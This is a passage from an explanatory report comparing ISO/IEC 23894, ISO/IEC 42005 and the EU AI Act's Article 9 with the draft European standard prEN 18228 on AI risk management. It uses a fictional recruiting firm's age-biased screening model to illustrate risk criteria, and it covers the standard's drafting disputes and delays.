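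Much of the wording in ISO/IEC 23894 supports the JRC's reading. The introduction gives the purpose of risk management as the "creation and protection of value", without saying for whom, and also mentions performance, innovation and the achievement of objectives. Clause 4 refers more explicitly to the organisation, whose needs risk management should address. The principles help the organisation manage the effects of uncertainty on "its objectives", and the clause describes AI as a source of new risks "for an organization". In clause 5.1, the governing body defines the objectives and the appetite for risk.

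Other passages do address effects on people. Clause 4 also advises organisations to consider a whole system's impact on the environment and stakeholders. In Table 1, SC 42 lists "equitable outcomes" and "human rights broadly" among the things AI can affect, and recommends consulting stakeholders about fairness and bias.

Clauses 6.4.2 and 6.4.3 are the strongest evidence against the criticism that the standard neglects harm to people. In the Azerbaijani version, organisations following these clauses assess the impacts on business, individuals and society separately. An organisation that follows this advice will have a written record of the harm it may do to other people.

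The standard therefore does not ignore harm to people. However, the JRC's point still holds for the next step, risk evaluation, in which the organisation compares its findings with criteria it wrote itself. The standard has no rule for weighing an applicant's lost chance of a job against an employer's savings. It encourages dialogue with stakeholders but does not require their agreement.

### What the choice of objectives can change

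The recruiting firm example, with illustrative figures, shows how much depends on this step. The firm's model wrongly rejects 30 more qualified older applicants a year than it would if it treated them like everyone else. For €40,000 a year, the firm could keep the model's training data up to date and have recruiters read borderline applications. Its lawyers estimate a 2% chance each year of a discrimination claim that would cost €500,000.

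The expected loss from such a claim is 2% of €500,000, or €10,000 a year. A firm that counts only this loss will accept the risk, because the fix costs €40,000 a year. Accepting the risk saves the firm €30,000 a year on average, but 30 people a year are wronged. Even if the fix removed the chance of a claim completely, it would pay for itself only if that chance had reached 8%.

The chance of a claim is low partly because few rejected applicants will find out that the model misjudged them, and even fewer will sue. A calculation based on the firm's own losses therefore gives the least weight to harm that victims cannot detect. The firm could also count the value of the good candidates it loses, but that may not change the result if it fills its vacancies anyway.

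A second firm has the same figures but has made fairness an objective. Its limit for the gap in wrongful-rejection rates is two percentage points, and the gap is six, so it must act whatever the expected cost of a claim. If the fix reduces the gap to two points, 20 fewer older applicants a year are wrongly rejected. Even if the fix removes the €10,000 expected loss, the firm pays a net €30,000 a year, or €1,500 for each wrongful rejection it prevents.

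Both firms could say they followed ISO/IEC 23894, provided that the first had identified and recorded the harm to applicants before accepting it. NIST's framework wouldn't necessarily lead to a different decision. Under it, the first firm would have to treat the 30 rejections as harm, but it could set its risk tolerance high enough to accept them, or argue that a lost interview is not the severe harm for which NIST recommends stopping. Age discrimination law might well forbid what the firm is doing, and organisations following either text are meant to take account of the law, but then the applicants' protection comes from the law.

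### A partial answer from ISO

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), partly answers the criticism. It has separate clauses on the people a system directly affects, benefits and harms, failures and foreseeable misuse, and measures to address harms. One annex classifies types of harm and benefit, and another explains how to use the standard with ISO/IEC 23894.

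Used with ISO/IEC 23894, it would give the recruiting firm a fuller account of what happens to applicants. The assessment could name older applicants as an affected group and describe what they lose, however likely they are to sue. Managers could still accept the risk, but they would know how it affects applicants.

An impact assessment does not settle what the organisation should do about its findings. INCITS/AI, working from a draft of ISO/IEC 42005, matched it to NIST's category on impacts on individuals, groups and society, but to none of the four Manage categories. This may overstate the gap, since the published standard has a clause on measures to address harms. But ISO/IEC 42005 is also guidance, so the first firm could complete the assessment, record 30 wrongful rejections a year and still decide not to spend the €40,000.

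## Why did Europe write a different standard for the AI Act?

An employer that follows ISO/IEC 23894 can record a harm to job applicants and then accept it. The EU's AI Act narrows that choice. It classes recruitment AI as high-risk, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risks those systems pose to other people. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. It had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard when the Act passed in 2024, but the committee wrote a different standard to support the Act.

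### What Article 9 requires

The AI Act is an EU product law, like those covering machinery, medical devices and toys. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) explains that these laws state what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The fictional recruiting firm is a provider if it built its screening model for its own use. If it bought the model, the provider is normally the supplier.

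Article 9 requires a documented process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates and evaluates them, and adopts measures against them. Once the system is on the market, the provider also evaluates risks that show up in monitoring data.

The measures have a fixed order, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 lists its treatment options without ranking them. The provider first removes or reduces each risk through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot remove, and gives information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations using the system. The recruiting firm would therefore have to improve its training data before relying on a warning to recruiters.

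The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. It must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

### How a standard gets legal effect

A provider can choose how to show that it meets Article 9, but a harmonised standard makes compliance easier to show. The Commission requests such a standard, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. An authority can still challenge the provider, but it has to show what is wrong.

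EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024 does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, though a buyer who sees "EN" on the cover could easily assume it does. CEN and CENELEC made the text available in February 2024, five months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) lists it as the European adoption of the 2023 international edition. Adoption makes a text a national standard in the 34 countries whose standards bodies belong to CEN and CENELEC, but a presumption of conformity depends on the Commission.

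As guidance, the text also lacks the requirements that a provider would have to meet to earn that presumption.

### The objections to the ISO/IEC text

The JRC, the Commission's science service, compared the available standards with the draft Act. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (2023) that the international standards under consideration "partially cover" the draft's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. This fairly mild assessment applied to the standards as a whole and left room to build on them.

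A year later the Commission was more critical. At a webinar on 30 May 2024, Soler Garrido named four areas in which ISO/IEC 23894 and the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act:

- Their objectives and terminology differ from the Act's, including the definition of risk.
- They focus on the organisation and say little about the product.
- They consist largely of guidance and contain few requirements.
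- They leave gaps in the technical coverage of the Act's requirements.

The difference in how risk is defined is the hardest to reconcile, because every later step depends on the definition. ISO 31000 counts good outcomes as risks, and one of its treatment options is to take more risk to pursue an opportunity, which Article 9 does not provide for.

The objection about guidance applies mainly to ISO/IEC 23894, since ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements. JTC 21 could have met that objection by changing "should" to "shall" where appropriate. The point about organisational focus fits ISO/IEC 23894, which gives organisations guidance on building risk management into their AI work, although it also covers effects on individuals and society. The slides do not list the coverage gaps, but the order of measures and the thresholds set before testing are two clear examples.

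The two analyses are not independent, because Soler Garrido led the 2023 study and the webinar's other speaker, Tatjana Evas, co-authored it. Both spoke for the institution that had ordered the new standards. Their main objections can still be checked against the wording of Article 9 and ISO/IEC 23894, and they are clearly right about the definition of risk and the lack of requirements.

### The case for building on international standards

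JTC 21 normally prefers international texts. It uses them wherever possible "to minimize divergence and speed up delivery", according to its August 2024 work programme, which is attached to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The World Trade Organization's code of practice also asks standards bodies to start from existing international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because they give too little protection.

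A company that sells a screening tool in Europe, Canada and Japan would rather run one risk process than two, and a company that already follows ISO/IEC 23894 has paid for the training and paperwork. A separate European standard adds a second set of definitions, so staff have to use "risk" in two different senses. The added cost is hardest on small firms.

The original proposal for the European standard took account of these interests. BSI's *AI Risk Management* records a plan to compare Article 9 with ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and other standards, then write text to fill the gaps. The result could have been a fairly short supplement.

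International standards were also available before harmonised ones. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2023) suggested that providers could use international standards for guidance in the meantime. This suggestion was still relevant three years later, when no harmonised standard on AI risk management existed. The paper takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, so the older vocabulary is evidently of some use in explaining Article 9.

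### JTC 21 goes its own way

In September 2024 ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, one on risk management and one on trustworthiness, "due to the specificities of the European context". The committee continued to work with ISO/IEC on other subjects, such as how AI systems log events, but worked separately on risk management, where the Act's legal concepts matter most.

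The project formally began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The working group then set up three teams, one each on terminology, the acceptability of risk, and how the new standard would fit with existing risk management frameworks.

The European standard's scope narrowed during drafting. The original proposal was for organisations and individuals "providing, using, or being affected by" AI products, and it covered impacts on organisations and markets as well as people. The draft that went out for comment in May 2026, prEN 18228, is for providers only. Its scope clause, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, adds that the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The phrase "managing risk faced by organizations" echoes the scope of ISO 31000, so JTC 21 has explicitly excluded that standard's subject.

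| | ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | prEN 18228, draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 26 pages | 71 pages |
| Form | Guidance | Requirements, with guidance |
| Users | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Testing | Field trials and simulations are among the suggested sources of evidence | A separate clause covers test plans, testing in real-world conditions and test reports |
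| Measures against risk | A list of options | A hierarchy of risk control |
| Role of ISO 31000 | Readers need it to use the standard | A one-page annex with no requirements |

Annex E of the draft is about ISO 31000. The annex is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it. The only other document users of the draft must apply is another European draft, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

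### What the draft counts as harm

JTC 21 took its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51 but changed the guide's definition of harm. In the draft, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or "interference with fundamental rights". Damage to property or the environment counts as harm only when it can lead to one of these.

An interference with a right impairs the protection that the right gives, even if the person affected loses nothing. Reading someone's private data without consent is an interference even if it has no further consequences. Covert surveillance can interfere with the privacy of people who never learn of it.

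The recruiting firm expected lawsuits to cost only €10,000 a year, partly because few rejected applicants would find out about the discrimination. Under the draft, a discriminatory rejection is a harm whether or not the applicant knows about it. The analysis excludes the €10,000 because it is a risk to the firm. Older applicants also fit the draft's definition of a vulnerable group, which includes people more exposed to risk because of a protected characteristic such as age.

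After identifying the hazards and estimating the risks, the provider evaluates them, applies controls and checks that the controls work. It then evaluates the residual risk that remains, both for individual risks and for the system as a whole. Further clauses cover collecting and reviewing information after release. An organisation used to ISO/IEC 23894 would recognise much of this sequence, but the separate judgement on overall residual risk would be new to it.

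### Who decides what is acceptable

The European draft also lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. The provider must set objective criteria, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the recruiting firm could still set its limit at ten percentage points and leave its model unchanged.

This approach comes from product safety. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems*, a page by the German electrotechnical association VDE, compares the new standard with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which contains almost the same sentence about criteria and levels. Makers of medical devices can use clinical data and many device-specific standards to set their limits, but a provider deciding how much age bias is tolerable has far less to draw on.

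The provider still has less discretion than under ISO/IEC 23894. JTC 21 defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", whereas ISO/IEC 23894 refers organisations to their own appetite for risk. The draft has an annex on the objective evidence behind the criteria and describes consultation as useful when providers define them. A firm that chose a ten-point gap would have to explain why society accepts it, and an authority could reject the explanation.

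Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks by design as far as is "technically feasible", and does not mention cost at that point. Retraining the screening model on better data is clearly feasible, so the firm could hardly justify refusing by arguing that lawsuits would be cheaper.

Harmonisation could weaken this protection in one respect. If the Commission cites the standard, a provider that follows the procedure gets the presumption of conformity even though it set its own limits. A lenient limit with thorough paperwork might then be harder to challenge than without the standard. The effect will depend largely on how strictly the final text controls the choice of criteria and how closely authorities examine it.

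### Can a standards committee judge fundamental rights?

Two disputes overlap, one about method and one about who sits on the committee. The method suits injuries because engineers can estimate how often a machine will crush a hand and how bad the injury will be. A court considering a limit on a right typically asks instead whether the limit has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. For example, EU law lets employers justify some differences of treatment by age, so a rejection rate alone cannot show whether a screening model discriminates unlawfully.

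JTC 21 has tried to distinguish in its draft between absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, and qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. An annex covers the criteria for accepting interferences with rights. But absolute rights fit badly into a method that ends with an acceptable residual risk, because hardly any system has a zero probability of failure. For qualified rights, a provider's staff have to predict what a court would decide.

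The best argument for the product-safety method is that it makes providers look for problems before release, whereas courts usually become involved only after someone has been harmed. There is also some evidence that companies can assess effects on rights in advance. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed providers and users of AI in fields such as employment, education and policing, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) says the agency's report shows that a rights-based approach is feasible. Whether a standards committee should define that approach is still an open question.

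Trade unions doubt that the committees are representative. ETUC (2025) described standard setting as an activity "primarily for business and by business". It considers this normal, but wants other groups to be able to take part when a standard affects them. In slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the unions said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. National standards bodies cast the votes, and the unions do not have the 34 experts they would need to lobby each one.

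Civil society had some part in the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes ETUC as an active contributor to the risk management standard, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, submitted documents to JTC 21 that touched on risk management. The standard's attention to vulnerable groups and to harms that victims never notice suggests that at least some participants were considering more than product defects.

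Outsiders find it hard to judge how much influence each side had. According to the European Ombudsman, when a complainant asked about JTC 21's minutes, the Commission replied that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing them widely. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that these were significant issues because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, also notes a 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to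 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The timetable

The standard is late. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, then by August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. JTC 21 finalised its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026.

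CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the vote. Greece accepted comments until 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and DIN accepted comments on a German and English edition until 11 November. In late October, the European Parliament still listed all the standards requested for high-risk AI, except the one on quality management, as under development.

That standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of what may follow. ETUC reported that the draft failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission nevertheless announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, about nine months after the enquiry closed. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, so it does not fill the gap for Article 9.

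iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for EN 18228. Nine months from the end of the German comment period would be August 2027. Neither date is safe, since the draft entered its enquiry almost 15 months after the date originally set for that stage.

The EU has meanwhile postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of these rules to the availability of standards and other support. Under the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

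If CEN and CENELEC publish the standard on the listed date, the recruiting firm will have about eight months to work with it before Article 9 applies to its model. Another delay of 15 months would push publication to the middle of 2028. The Commission could then issue its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. Without the standard or common specifications, the firm would have to use its own evidence to show that it complies with Article 9.
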